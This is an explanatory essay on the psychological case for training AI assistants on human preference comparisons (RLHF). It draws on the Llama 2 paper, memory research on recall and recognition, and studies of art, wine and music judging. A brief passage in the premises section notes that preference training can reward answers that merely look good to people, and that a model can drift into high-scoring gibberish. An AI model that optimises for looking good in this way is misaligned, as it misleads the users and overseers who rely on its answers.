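# Can people judge what they cannot make? The psychological case for training AI on human preferences

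## What is the argument for training AI on judgments instead of examples?

An AI assistant begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, mostly web pages, to predict the next word. Such a model can continue a sentence, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. People can help by writing good answers for the model to imitate, or by reading the model's own answers and saying which are better. Training a model to produce answers that people rate highly is called preference training, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). ChatGPT, Claude and other widely used assistants have all gone through it.

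Some of the people who build AI assistants argue that a model that copies human answers can get no better than the people who wrote them. They say that learning from human judgments lets a model surpass those people, because people can recognise good work that they could not produce themselves. Much of this argument is a claim about human psychology that people were making long before computers existed.

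### One prompt, two kinds of training

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained them. One of the prompts in the paper is a request for a poem to help the writer remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each.

In the first kind of training, an annotator, a person paid to produce training data, writes the poem. The published poem has helium filling balloons and lithium holding battery charge. An answer that a person writes for a model to imitate is called a demonstration, and training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning. Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations. The model works through the annotator's poem one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every token that could come next, and the training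 adjusts the model to make the annotator's actual token more probable. This procedure treats good and bad lines alike. The published poem's line for oxygen actually describes nitrogen, which makes up more of the air, and a model trained on the poem learns that line too.

The second kind is a preference comparison. The annotator writes only the prompt, two versions of the model each produce an answer, and the annotator picks the better one. Suppose that one poem puts boron before beryllium, while the other has the right order but an uneven rhythm. The annotator might choose the second and mark it "slightly better", one of four grades that ran from "significantly better" down to negligibly better or unsure. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, about fifty for every demonstration. Developers ask for a choice rather than a mark out of ten because people use scales differently and their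 marks are noisy, according to Hugging Face's 2022 tutorial *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*.

People cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so a second model stands in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, its prediction of how highly people would rate the answer. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, developers commonly link such scores to people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

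P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two poems with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a poem that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen poem was ahead by 2 and 2.13 if it was behind by 2. Training shifts the scores to make such misses rarer.

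The last step uses the scores to change the assistant. For most of the work on Llama 2, Meta had the model write many answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the model on it. Meta later added proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that scores one answer at a time and makes high-scoring answers more probable. Annotators then compared answers from the improved model, and the cycle repeated. The model can therefore learn from a poem that no annotator wrote, or perhaps could have written.

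Developers have usually combined the two kinds of training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set this pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their team of 40 contractors first supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then ranked model outputs for about 33,000. Christiano and colleagues had already used comparisons in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the reason for using them has changed little. Many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write down as an exact formula, according to RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Newer methods, described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. For tasks with checkable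 answers, developers also use automatic checks in place of human opinion.

### "Beyond Human Supervision"

When the Llama 2 project began, many of its researchers preferred demonstrations. Thomas Scialom, who led the work, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that he first planned to buy 100,000 more demonstrations and a few comparisons, which he included mainly because everyone else was collecting them. A few weeks later, he said, the team compared the model's answers with the annotators' and found the model's better most of the time. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues put it more mildly, reporting that in a check of 180 examples the model's outputs were "often competitive with" the handwritten ones. They moved their effort to comparisons.

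The passage "Beyond Human Supervision" explains the change of mind with two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is about consistency. Annotators vary, and a model that imitates them learns their bad answers as well as their good ones. When the same people compare two answers, they arguably disagree less, so the reward model soon learns to give the worst answers low scores, and the model being trained stops producing them. This could make a model better than the average annotator without anyone having to judge work better than they could produce. For example, someone who wrote a clumsy poem can recognize the next day that it is clumsy.

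Touvron and colleagues also argue that imitation is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". During preference training, the model may find ways of writing that even the best annotators would not have found, but people can still compare the results, "beyond their own writing competencies". Touvron and colleagues give the example of art, which people can appreciate and criticise even though few are accomplished artists. They propose that preference training fundamentally drives the superior writing of language models.

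Others in the field have said much the same. Scialom said on Latent Space that he is terrible at writing haikus but can tell which of two he prefers. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that everyone can be a film critic but almost no one can make a film, and concluded that models can go on improving "far beyond what human capability is" (quoted on the blog ht0324). The alignment researcher Jan Leike has claimed more generally that evaluation is easier than generation. In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a "generator-discriminator gap", meaning that for many problems, such as writing a poem about paperclips, an annotator finds it much easier to select the best of a few answers than to write the ideal one.

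Karpathy makes a weaker claim than Wang. He argues that comparing answers takes less effort than writing them, so the same money buys more data. That would justify preference training even if it never made a model better than its annotators. Wang's ceiling argument is that preference training can make an assistant better than the people who trained it.

### Cooks, carpenters and essayists

Aristotle discusses the same question in Book III of the *Politics*, when he asks whether ordinary citizens should elect magistrates and call them to account. He first considers the objection that only a physician can judge whether another physician has treated a patient well, and only those who know geometry can pick a good geometrician. He replies that a crowd can pool its partial judgments, since "some understand one part, and some another", which he thinks makes the many better judges of music and poetry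 than a single man. He adds that in some arts the maker is not the best judge. The householder judges the house better than the builder does, the pilot judges the rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges the feast better than the cook.

The guest has eaten the dinner as a guest, which the cook may not have done. That is a good reason to trust users' judgments of things made for use, though Aristotle limits the claim to "some arts". It is less clear that this reasoning answers the case of the physician. An assistant does both kinds of work, since it might write a poem for memorising the elements, which is like the dinner, or give advice about a rash, which is like the physician's treatment.

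Samuel Johnson made a version of this argument about critics. *Boswell's Life of Johnson, 1763* records that Boswell and two friends had published a pamphlet that year attacking *Elvira*, a tragedy by David Mallet. One of the friends, Dempster, later said they hardly had a right to abuse the play when neither of them could write one nearly so good. Johnson disagreed. "You may scold a carpenter who has made you a bad table," he said, even if you cannot make one yourself, since making tables is not your trade.

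A person's production level is the quality of the best work they can make with a given amount of time and effort. Scialom invited his interviewers to take five seconds to think of a haiku, and nearly everyone's production level is low with so little time. An evening to work on it would raise that level, so some of the gap between what people can judge and what they can write comes only from a shortage of time.

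Judging work above one's own production level involves two separate abilities. Recognising better work means telling that a work is better than one's own, while ranking above one's own level means telling which of two such works is better. For example, suppose a weak essayist, whose best essay would get 4 out of 10 from a perfect grader, reads one essay that deserves a 7 and another that deserves a 9. The essayist needs only recognition to see that both are better than their own work, but needs ranking to see that the 9 is better than the 7.

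Suppose an essayist who writes at the level of a 4 can recognize weak essays but can't rank essays better than their own. The essayist compares a model's essays, which range from 2 to 9. Training on these comparisons will push the model away from its 2s and 3s, and its average may end up above 4, since some of the remaining essays are good. But a 7 and a 9 are both better than anything the essayist could write, so the essayist can only guess which is better. Nothing in the training then draws the model towards the 9s. A model can keep improving past its judges' level only if they can rank essays above that level more accurately than chance.

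Dempster doubted that the critics had the right to call *Elvira* bad, because he thought it was better than anything they could write. Calling it bad meant ranking it below even better tragedies. Johnson thought they were entitled to do so. His example of a bad table makes his case look easier than it is, because a wobble is easy to notice.

### The premises

Set out in full, the ceiling argument has five premises.

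1. **People can rank works that both exceed their own production level.** The Llama 2 passage supports this with the parallel to art, which is an analogy and not a test.

2. **They can do so in the tasks that assistants perform.** Good taste in films may not carry over to tax advice or computer code. Of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for comparisons, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing of some kind, 12.4% asked open questions and 4.2% wanted a summary, so even one developer's annotators had to judge quite different things.

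3. **Imitation cannot take a model above the level of its examples.** "Level" could mean the average demonstration or the best one, and the difference matters. In the check of 180 examples by Touvron and colleagues, the model that held its own against the annotators had trained on demonstrations alone. That fits a cap at the level of the best annotators, but not a cap below the typical one. And if imitation could carry a model past even the best of them, human judgment would lose its special role, however good people are at it.

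4. **Comparisons can become a signal that improves a model.** The reward model has to pick up what people prefer, and it does so imperfectly. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of test pairs where the annotator had called one answer significantly better, and on 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, which is close to guessing.

5. **The signal stays tied to quality as the model improves.** A reward model learns from one set of answers and then has to score new ones. Touvron and colleagues warn that its accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar answers, and they gathered fresh comparisons every week for that reason. Hugging Face describes a further precaution, a penalty on drifting too far from the original model, without which the assistant can start to write gibberish that earns high scores. There is also a worry about the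 people themselves. Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, points out that preference training aims at "what looks good to humans", which is a stand-in for solving the problem correctly.

The Llama 2 project provides a small example of the last of these premises. The third version of the model was better overall but worse at making poems rhyme. The team suspected forgetting, because that version had been trained only on answers from the previous one. They fixed the problem by bringing back the best answers from earlier rounds.

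### Three kinds of gap

A generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a person or language model can judge a kind of work and how well they can produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complain that people speak of "the" gap when they mean quite different things, and they distinguish three kinds.

People can recognise some facts that they cannot recall. Someone who cannot answer "What is the capital of France?" may still recognise "Paris" as correct. The gap between recall and recognition looks larger when the wrong answers are easy to reject, as "Banana" is compared with "London".

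Checking a solution can take much less computation than finding one. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 will probably have to try many, but can confirm 83 and 97 with one multiplication. In this case the judge needs only a procedure, without taste or having seen the answer before, and the procedure works just as well when the solver is far cleverer than the judge.

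When people talk about art, they have in mind an aesthetic gap between what they can judge and what they can make. Davidson and colleagues give the example of recognising Shakespeare's brilliance without being able to explain it, let alone reproduce it. Aesthetic quality is difficult to measure objectively, so it is hard to establish that the judge is right.

Judging the periodic-table poem involves some of each. An annotator may recognise that beryllium occurs in emeralds even if they couldn't have thought of it themselves. Checking that ten elements are in the right order, one to a line and in rhyme, takes much less time than arranging them that way. But there is no answer key for deciding which of two correct and clever poems is better, and the comparison with art has to hold for that judgment.

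## Why is recognising easier than recalling, and when is it not?

People who cannot think of a name often know it as soon as they hear it. Psychologists have studied this gap between recall and recognition for decades, and it is probably a large part of why the ceiling argument sounds plausible. If recognising were easier than producing for every kind of material, premise 1 would have good initial support.

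In the usual experiment, people first study a list of words or pictures. In free recall, as Crump Lab's *Memory II* describes it, they later get a blank sheet of paper and write down as many items as they can, in any order. In cued recall, they get a hint for each item. In a recognition test, they see the old items mixed with new ones and say which ones they studied.

Bainbridge, Hall and Baker (2019), in *Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall*, used all three tests with photographs. Thirty people studied 30 scenes for ten seconds each, spent 11 minutes on a number task, and then drew every scene they could remember, 12.1 on average. The experimenters then gave them a typical object for each scene, such as a bed for the bedroom, and they drew another 5.7. So about a third of the scenes they drew came only after a hint.

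Raw scores on these tests are not comparable, because people can guess. Someone who remembers nothing will score close to zero on a free recall test. Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, put the chance of guessing correctly at 50% for a true–false question and 20–25% for a choice among four or five answers. A student who knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest should therefore score 62.5% on average.

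Yes-or-no recognition tests have a worse problem, since a participant who calls every word old will "recognise" the whole list. Researchers therefore compare the hit rate, which is the share of old items that a person calls old, with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of new items that they wrongly call old. A hit rate of 80% is good evidence of memory if the false-alarm rate is 12%, but no evidence if both rates are 80%.

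### A search and then a check

Even after these corrections, people usually score higher on recognition than on recall. Walter Kintsch in 1970, and John Anderson and Gordon Bower in 1972, explained this with what psychologists call the generate-and-recognise account. To recall that "collar" was on the list, a person has to search memory for words that might have been there, then check each one and write down those that seem right. In a recognition test the experimenter supplies the word, so the person only has to check it.

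P(recall) = P(the search finds the word) × P(the word passes the check)

If the search finds "collar" 60% of the time and the check accepts it 80% of the time, the person will recall it 48% of the time and recognise it 80% of the time. Preference training divides the work in a similar way, with the model searching and the annotator only checking.

Tversky (1973), in *Encoding processes in recognition and recall*, reviewed evidence that the two steps, search and check, are separate. People who are trying to learn a list recall more of it than people who are not, but recognise hardly any more. Grouping the words helps recall but not recognition, and studying other, similar lists hurts only recall. These results make sense if all three factors affect the search but not the check. Harry Bahrick was also able to use separate measures of searching and recognising to predict how well people would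 recall words when given a prompt.

The check itself seems to use either familiarity or recollection, according to the dual-process account that Taylor and Henson (2012) explain in *Could masked conceptual primes increase recollection?* Familiarity is a single signal of strength, with no detail attached. Recollection brings back something about the original occasion that the test does not show, for example that the word "collar" appeared at the top of the screen, so it is a kind of cued recall. Recognition is therefore easier partly because familiarity can provide the answer without any recall.

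Familiarity is easy to manipulate, however. Taylor and Henson describe experiments by Jacoby and Whitehouse, who flashed a word too briefly for people to notice it and then showed the same word as a test item. The flash made people more likely to say they had studied the word, whether or not they had. The usual explanation is that it made the word easier to read, and people mistook that ease for memory.

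People can also produce possible answers to help them judge. When asked whether a word appeared at the top or bottom of the screen, a participant might picture it in each place and see which feels familiar. Taylor and Henson point out that this works only when there are few possibilities to try.

### Words that people recall but do not recognise

The generate-and-recognise account makes the risky prediction that people should never be better at recalling words than at recognising them. On this account, recalling a word requires both generating it and recognising it, and the product of two probabilities can't exceed either one.

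Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had 16 psychology students learn 48 pairs of words such as AIR–PORT and HOME–STEAD. They practised until they could recall the second word of every pair when shown the first, in two consecutive rounds without a mistake. Each student then got an alphabetical list that mixed the 48 second words with 48 new ones, and had unlimited time to tick the words they had just learned. On average they ticked 43.4 of the 48, missing four or five words that they had recalled correctly minutes earlier.

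In the recognition test, the students no longer had the first words as cues. AIR readily brings PORT to mind, but PORT on its own might suggest ships or a drink. Tulving thought that recall would have been much worse without the first words, and that recognition would have been at least as good as recall if AIR had appeared next to PORT in the test. On this view, neither task is easier in itself, and performance depends on how well the cues in the test help people retrieve what they stored.

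In 1973 Tulving and Donald Thomson used the same idea to challenge the generate-and-recognise account directly. Their participants studied pairs such as ground–COLD. Later they wrote down the words that "hot" brought to mind, and "cold" was often among them. When asked to mark any words they had studied, they often passed over "cold", yet many could recall it when they saw "ground". They had generated the right word and then rejected it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every successful recall ends with the same check. Defenders of the account replied that memory may store different senses of a word separately, so the "cold" of "hot and cold" was not quite the item people had studied. This reply preserves the theory, but it still means that a person can have the right answer in front of them and fail to recognise it.

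Other signs suggest that recognition is more than an easier version of recall. People recall common words better than rare ones, but recognise rare words better than common ones. Common words probably come to mind more easily, while a rare word that feels familiar is more likely to feel that way because it was on the list. *Bilingual Proficiency Effects on Word Recall and Recognition* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar between languages. Chinese students who had studied 60 words in English recognised them better than other students recognised the same words in Chinese, their stronger language, but the English group had no such advantage in free recall. Bainbridge and colleagues also compared their photographs one by one and found no relation between how well people recalled a scene and how well they recognised it.

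### "Collar" or "shirt"?

The difficulty of a recognition test depends heavily on the wrong alternatives, which psychologists call lures. Huff, Bodner and Gretz (2020), in *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, had 66 people read lists of related words aloud. One list contained "blouse", "collar", "button" and "pants", but not "shirt", the word they all suggest. When tested later, people correctly said they had read 80% of the words from the lists, but they also said they had read 62% of the missing words like "shirt". They made the same mistake with 23% of the other unread words that fitted a list, such as "tie", and with 12% of ordinary words from lists they had not read, such as "candy".

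Suppose that one of these readers now has to say which of two words was on the list, and the right answer is "collar". Signal detection theory, the standard model of such choices, treats familiarity as a quantity that varies from word to word along a bell curve. The distance between the curves for old words and lures, written d′, comes from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If the two curves are equally wide, the chance of a correct choice is the share of the bell curve below d′/√2.

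| Wrong alternative | Share of such words called old | d′ | Expected correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "candy" | 12% | 2.02 | 92% |
| "tie" | 23% | 1.58 | 87% |
| "shirt" | 62% | 0.54 | 65% |

The reader's memory of "collar" is the same in every row. Choosing it over "candy" is almost trivial, but when the alternative is "shirt", the reader does not do much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

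Long experience with something does not always help people recognise it among close alternatives. In 1979 Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams showed Americans 15 drawings of a US penny, only one accurate, and fewer than half picked the right one. The wrong drawings changed details such as which way Lincoln faces or where the date is. People had never needed those details, because colour and size are enough to tell a penny from a dime. *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Understudied U.S. Coins* reports a follow-up in which people studied an unfamiliar dime for one minute and then recalled it better than the penny. Having a reason to look at the details seems to have helped their memory more than years of exposure.

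An annotator who chooses between a poem and a page of gibberish is making the "candy" choice. As a model improves, both poems in a pair are more often competent, and the choice becomes more like "collar" against "shirt". Many people may know good writing only about as well as Americans know the penny, because they have read a great deal of it without ever having to say which of two good pieces was better.

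### Understanding and speaking

In language, too, people can usually judge more than they can produce. Helen Benedict followed eight infants in a 1979 study and found that they understood 50 words at about 13 months but did not say 50 until about 18 months. Adults also understand more words (their passive vocabulary) than they use (their active vocabulary).

One reason is that partial knowledge can be enough for understanding. The rest of the sentence and the situation help a listener, who often needs only a rough meaning. A reader who knows only that "lugubrious" means something like "gloomy" can follow a sentence that contains it, but probably can't tell whether "doleful" would have been a better word there. An annotator needs to make that sort of judgment to rank two well-written answers.

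Sometimes production comes before comprehension. Petra Hendriks and Jennifer Spenader discuss a well-known case in *When Production Precedes Comprehension* (2006). Children of about five use "him" and "himself" correctly in their own speech, but when they hear "Bert is washing him", they often accept that Bert might be washing himself. An adult rules this out because a speaker who meant it would have said "himself". Hendriks and Spenader argue that children cannot yet reason about what the speaker could have said instead. If they are right, fully understanding even a short sentence requires some thought about how one would produce it.

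### Sensing that a puzzle has a solution

Memory experiments test people on things they have already seen. In 1990, Kenneth Bowers and colleagues came closer to the annotator's position by using puzzles that people had not solved. As *Intuition and Insight* (Zander, Öllinger and Volz, 2016) describes the task, participants see three words and judge whether a fourth word connects them. SEA connects SALT, DEEP and FOAM, for example, but nothing connects DREAM, BALL and BOOK. People can tell the two kinds of puzzle apart better than chance even when they cannot find the fourth word.

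The ability is real but weak. Remmers, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency*, showed people each puzzle for a second and a half, gave them two seconds to judge whether it had a solution, and then asked for the solution. They excluded every puzzle that a person had solved. Among the rest, 35 healthy volunteers correctly said that a puzzle had a solution for 47% of the solvable ones, and wrongly said the same of 28% of the unsolvable ones. By the same calculation as for "collar", they would pick the solvable puzzle out of a pair about 64% of the time.

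It is also unclear what the hunch is based on. People tend to read connected words faster and to like them more, and one theory holds that they rely on this small pleasure. Remmers and colleagues printed some puzzles in higher contrast to make them easier to read, but this had no significant effect, whereas the pleasantness of the words did. Patients with depression, the other half of the study, were more likely to see a connection among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones, and the healthy volunteers did not differ significantly from them in this.

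Other problems may give people no useful hunch. Zander and colleagues report an experiment in which people rated how close they felt to a solution as they worked. The ratings predicted success on algebra problems but not on insight problems, where the answer tends to come all at once.

### Do good choosers also write good answers?

Exams offer far more data than word puzzles because schools have long tested the same subjects with both multiple-choice and written questions. Breuer and colleagues combined 102 studies and found that people scored 0.65 standard deviations higher when they could choose an answer than when they had to write one. An average multiple-choice score would beat about 74% of the written scores. Some of that difference comes from guessing.

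The two kinds of score are also correlated. Michael Rodriguez pooled earlier research in 2003 and found a correlation of 0.67, the same figure that Breuer and colleagues reached twenty years later. The correlation falls short of 1 partly because no exam measures anyone exactly. Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, reviewed the research for medical schools and concluded that both formats measure essentially the same thing, at least in mathematics, the physical sciences, biology and medicine.

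Even if everyone scored 20 points higher on the multiple-choice paper, the correlation could still be perfect. But a high correlation does mean that the people who are best at choosing answers are mostly the people who are best at giving them, which makes it harder to argue that someone who writes badly may well be an excellent judge.

The subject makes a difference, though. *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* reports correlations between the multiple-choice and written halves of US Advanced Placement exams, which school students take for college credit. After correction for noise, the correlations were 0.96 in physics, around 0.9 in history and only about 0.8 in English, where the written half consisted of three essays. English may therefore have more students who do well on multiple choice but write poorly. But the multiple-choice questions have an answer key and do not ask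 students which of two essays is better, so the correlation may be lower just because reading and writing are different skills.

### Nothing to match

In every memory experiment described here, the right answer depends on something the participant encountered earlier. Taylor and Henson note that in a recognition test on ordinary words, participants judge whether "collar" was on a particular list, not whether they have ever seen the word before. A witness who builds up a likeness of a suspect by choosing among faces is also trying to match a face they saw. But someone reading a new haiku has no memory of the right haiku to compare it with.

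Parts of an annotator's job work like a recognition test, such as checking the line about beryllium and emeralds. Recognition can let people approve an answer they could not have written. But it is limited to what they have already learned, and it doesn't help them choose between two factually accurate poems.

To choose the better of two poems, a reader needs standards, presumably built up from other poems. Comparing a poem with a standard involves checking but no searching, so the generate-and-recognise account gives some reason to expect judging to take less effort than writing. That is enough to support Karpathy's argument that comparisons are a cheaper kind of data. The ceiling argument holds only if the standards are also right, and fine enough to separate two poems that are both better than the reader's own. A reader without such standards might fall back on familiarity, which would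 favour the poem most like everything they have read before.

The word puzzles come closest to what premise 1 requires, because people judged them without having found or been shown the solution. But they judged only whether a solution existed, not which of two solutions was better.

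## Can people who do not make art, wine or music judge it well?

Choosing between two good poems requires standards that some people spend years acquiring. These connoisseurs learn to judge a kind of work closely, often without being able to make it, like a wine critic who has never run a vineyard. If they judge well, that supports the Llama 2 team's comparison with art to some extent. But most annotators are not connoisseurs, so it also matters how well untrained people judge.

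### Critics who do not paint

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume listed five marks of a good critic: good sense, freedom from prejudice, practice with the art in question, experience comparing many works of different quality, and what he called delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient in a mixture, however faint. None of these requires the critic to make anything. By practice Hume meant looking at the same kind of work repeatedly, which he thought improves judgment much as practice improves a craftsman's hand. He also thought very few people qualify as good critics.

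Hume explains delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, compared connoisseurs to skilled craftsmen in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He argued that tea tasters and diagnosticians learn from a master's example rather than from rules, and often cannot say what they base their judgments on. On this view, people can judge well by standards they cannot define, but only after a long apprenticeship, which few annotators have had.

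In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the ability to judge a craft without practising it "technical connoisseurship". They describe it as "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself" (quoted in Reagle 2009, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*). For example, an architect who has never laid a tile can recommend tiles after years of working with people who lay them.

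Collins and Evans trust judgments most when they go downward, from someone who knows more about a field to the work of someone who knows less. A chess teacher can see why a beginner's move is bad, but a beginner who watches a grandmaster give up a queen can't tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder, and may feel sure anyway. The direction depends on knowledge of the field rather than manual skill, so a critic who can't draw may still be judging downward when looking at a student's drawing. An annotator is judging upward when a model's legal answer draws on more law than the annotator knows.

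### Repeating a verdict, sharing it and being right

A judge is reliable if they give the same verdict when they judge the same work again. Judges agree if they give the same verdict as each other. Verdicts are valid to the extent that they match a standard of quality independent of the judges.

If everyone on a wine panel always prefers the sweetest wine, each of them is reliable and they all agree, but sweetness may have nothing to do with quality. A panel can also agree without being reliable, for example if everyone prefers the lightest wine on a hot day and the heaviest on a cold day. Unreliable verdicts can still contain information. Someone who picks the better of two wines 60% of the time, with independent errors, will contradict themselves 48% of the time when they judge the same pair twice, but the majority of 101 such verdicts would be right about 98% of the time.

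Poor reliability does limit what a single verdict is worth. Judge accuracy is the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality, and if the judge's errors on two occasions are independent, it has a ceiling:

judge accuracy ≤ √(correlation between first scores and repeat scores)

If a judge's repeat scores correlate at 0.5 with their first scores, their accuracy cannot be above 0.71. Consistent scores don't guarantee any accuracy, because judges who love sweet wine could repeat their scores perfectly and still have an accuracy of zero.

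### Rothko and the elephants

Many people who see an abstract expressionist painting say a child could have done it. In 2011 the psychologists Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner tested whether people can tell the difference. They showed art students and other students pairs of similar-looking images, one by a professional such as Mark Rothko and one by a child, chimpanzee, monkey or elephant. They asked which image each student liked more and which was better, according to the abstract reprinted in Bownds (2011), *A monkey could paint that well!... apparently not*. The first pairs had no labels, while later pairs had labels such as "artist" and "child", which were sometimes swapped.

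Both groups chose the professional's painting roughly 60–70% of the time, more often than chance. The art students liked the professional work more often than the others did, but the two groups did about equally well when asked which image was better. False labels did not reverse the result. The researchers told HuffPost (2011) that students who chose a Rothko tended to say it looked planned, while those who chose a child's or an animal's picture talked about its colours or brush strokes. Winner (2018) later concluded that "lay viewers see more in abstract art than they realize".

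The study's answer key records who painted each picture, not how good it is. Signs of planning are good evidence that an adult professional made a painting, but a carefully planned painting can still be dull. *Traces of Intentionality* (Straffon, Perea‐García and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the earlier studies used prominent artists, so viewers may have been responding to high quality rather than to a human hand. Either way, the students were distinguishing a master's work from a child's or an elephant's. That may count as recognising better work, if we assume that most of them could not paint a Rothko, but nobody asked them to rank one Rothko above another.

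People may simply like what they have seen before. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting showed undergraduates famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often. The students then chose the lesser-known paintings more often than students without the extra exposure. If taste is only familiarity, famous paintings may just be the ones that museums and books have shown most often.

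Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, discuss their experiment on whether repeated exposure also makes people like bad art more. They used landscapes by John Everett Millais, the English Pre-Raphaelite, and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, people liked the Kinkades less after repeated exposure and the Millais landscapes more, whereas familiarity alone would have made them like both more.

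The study is some evidence that people can rank work above their own level, because Kinkade was a competent professional and most viewers were comparing two painters far better than themselves. However, the researchers chose only two painters and decided in advance which was the good one. People could tire of Kinkade's glowing colours for reasons largely unrelated to quality. If the result does reflect quality, it also suggests that a first look can mislead, which is a concern because annotators usually judge an answer soon after first reading it.

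### Bronze, then gold

Wine competitions are a good place to test judges' reliability because the organisers can secretly pour the same wine twice. Hodgson did this from 2005 to 2008 (*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, 2008). Each panel of four expert judges received 30 glasses at a time, three of them from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year.

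About 10% of the judges kept all three glasses of the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine a bronze and a gold. The awards depended solely on the wine in only about half of the panels. Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, as one would expect if poor work is easier to identify than excellent work.

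These judges were experts, so the results cast doubt on the idea that practice makes tasters consistent. But the experiment measured only reliability, so it can't show whether the consistent judges were more accurate on average than the erratic ones.

Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, looked at whether people enjoy expensive wine more than cheap wine when they don't know the prices. At 17 tastings in the United States, 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines, which cost from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. They rated each wine bad, okay, good or great, and neither they nor the people pouring knew which wine was which.

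On a 100-point scale, untrained tasters would rate a wine that cost ten times as much as another about four points lower. The 12% of tasters with some wine training would rate it about seven points higher, though their preference for expensive wine was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Price and training together accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in the ratings.

Price is a poor measure of a wine's quality, since it also reflects scarcity and fashion. Goldstein and colleagues describe a more direct test by Roman Weil, who used pairs of wines that were identical except for the year. The critic Robert Parker had rated one year from "average" to "appalling" and the other from "excellent" to "the finest". Weil poured three glasses, two from the same bottle, and asked tasters to find the odd one out. They chose correctly 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected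 from guessing.

If some tasters can taste the difference and the rest guess, the share who can taste it is:

(0.41 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.12

So only about one taster in nine noticed a difference that a leading critic thought enormous. Weil also found that the tasters who picked out the odd glass were about as likely to prefer the bad year as the good one. This is less damning than it sounds, because most of that group had only guessed correctly. Even if everyone who could taste the difference had preferred the good year, only about 64% of the group would have preferred it.

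Most of Weil's tasters could not tell the two wines apart, so they had no basis for ranking them. Goldstein's untrained tasters may have known perfectly well what they enjoyed, even though they did not prefer the more expensive wines.

### Six seconds of a piano competition

In 2013 Chia-Jung Tsay, a psychologist and trained pianist, published experiments in which people saw or heard six-second clips of the three finalists in classical music competitions and tried to pick the winner. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) reports that in one experiment, 106 people with little or no experience of classical music picked the winner 52.5% of the time from silent video, but only 25.5% from sound alone. Chance was 33.3%. Professional musicians did no better, with 46.6% from silent video and 20.5% from sound.

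People did not expect this. When Tsay offered a bonus for correct guesses and let participants choose the type of recording, 58.5% chose sound alone and only about 14% chose silent video.

Oddly, people who heard only the sound did worse than chance. To do so reliably, they must share some preference that runs against the jury's decision, at least in the clips Tsay used, which would mean that they agree with one another but don't judge accurately. Accuracy here, though, only means matching the verdict of a jury that saw the performers as well as heard them, so silent video may reveal what impressed the jury rather than who played best.

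Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, repeated the experiment with 375 people and nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips. They found the same pattern, but weaker, with 38.7% correct from silent video and 29.7% from sound. They then ran two new versions in which people chose between two performers, so chance was 50%.

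In one version, 300 people compared winners with runners-up, using different clips. They were right 51.1% of the time from silent video and 44.6% from sound. In the other, 150 people compared winners with players whom the juries had eliminated in earlier rounds, so the players differed more. They were right 68.4% of the time from sound alone, 63.6% from sound and video together, and 45.2% from silent video.

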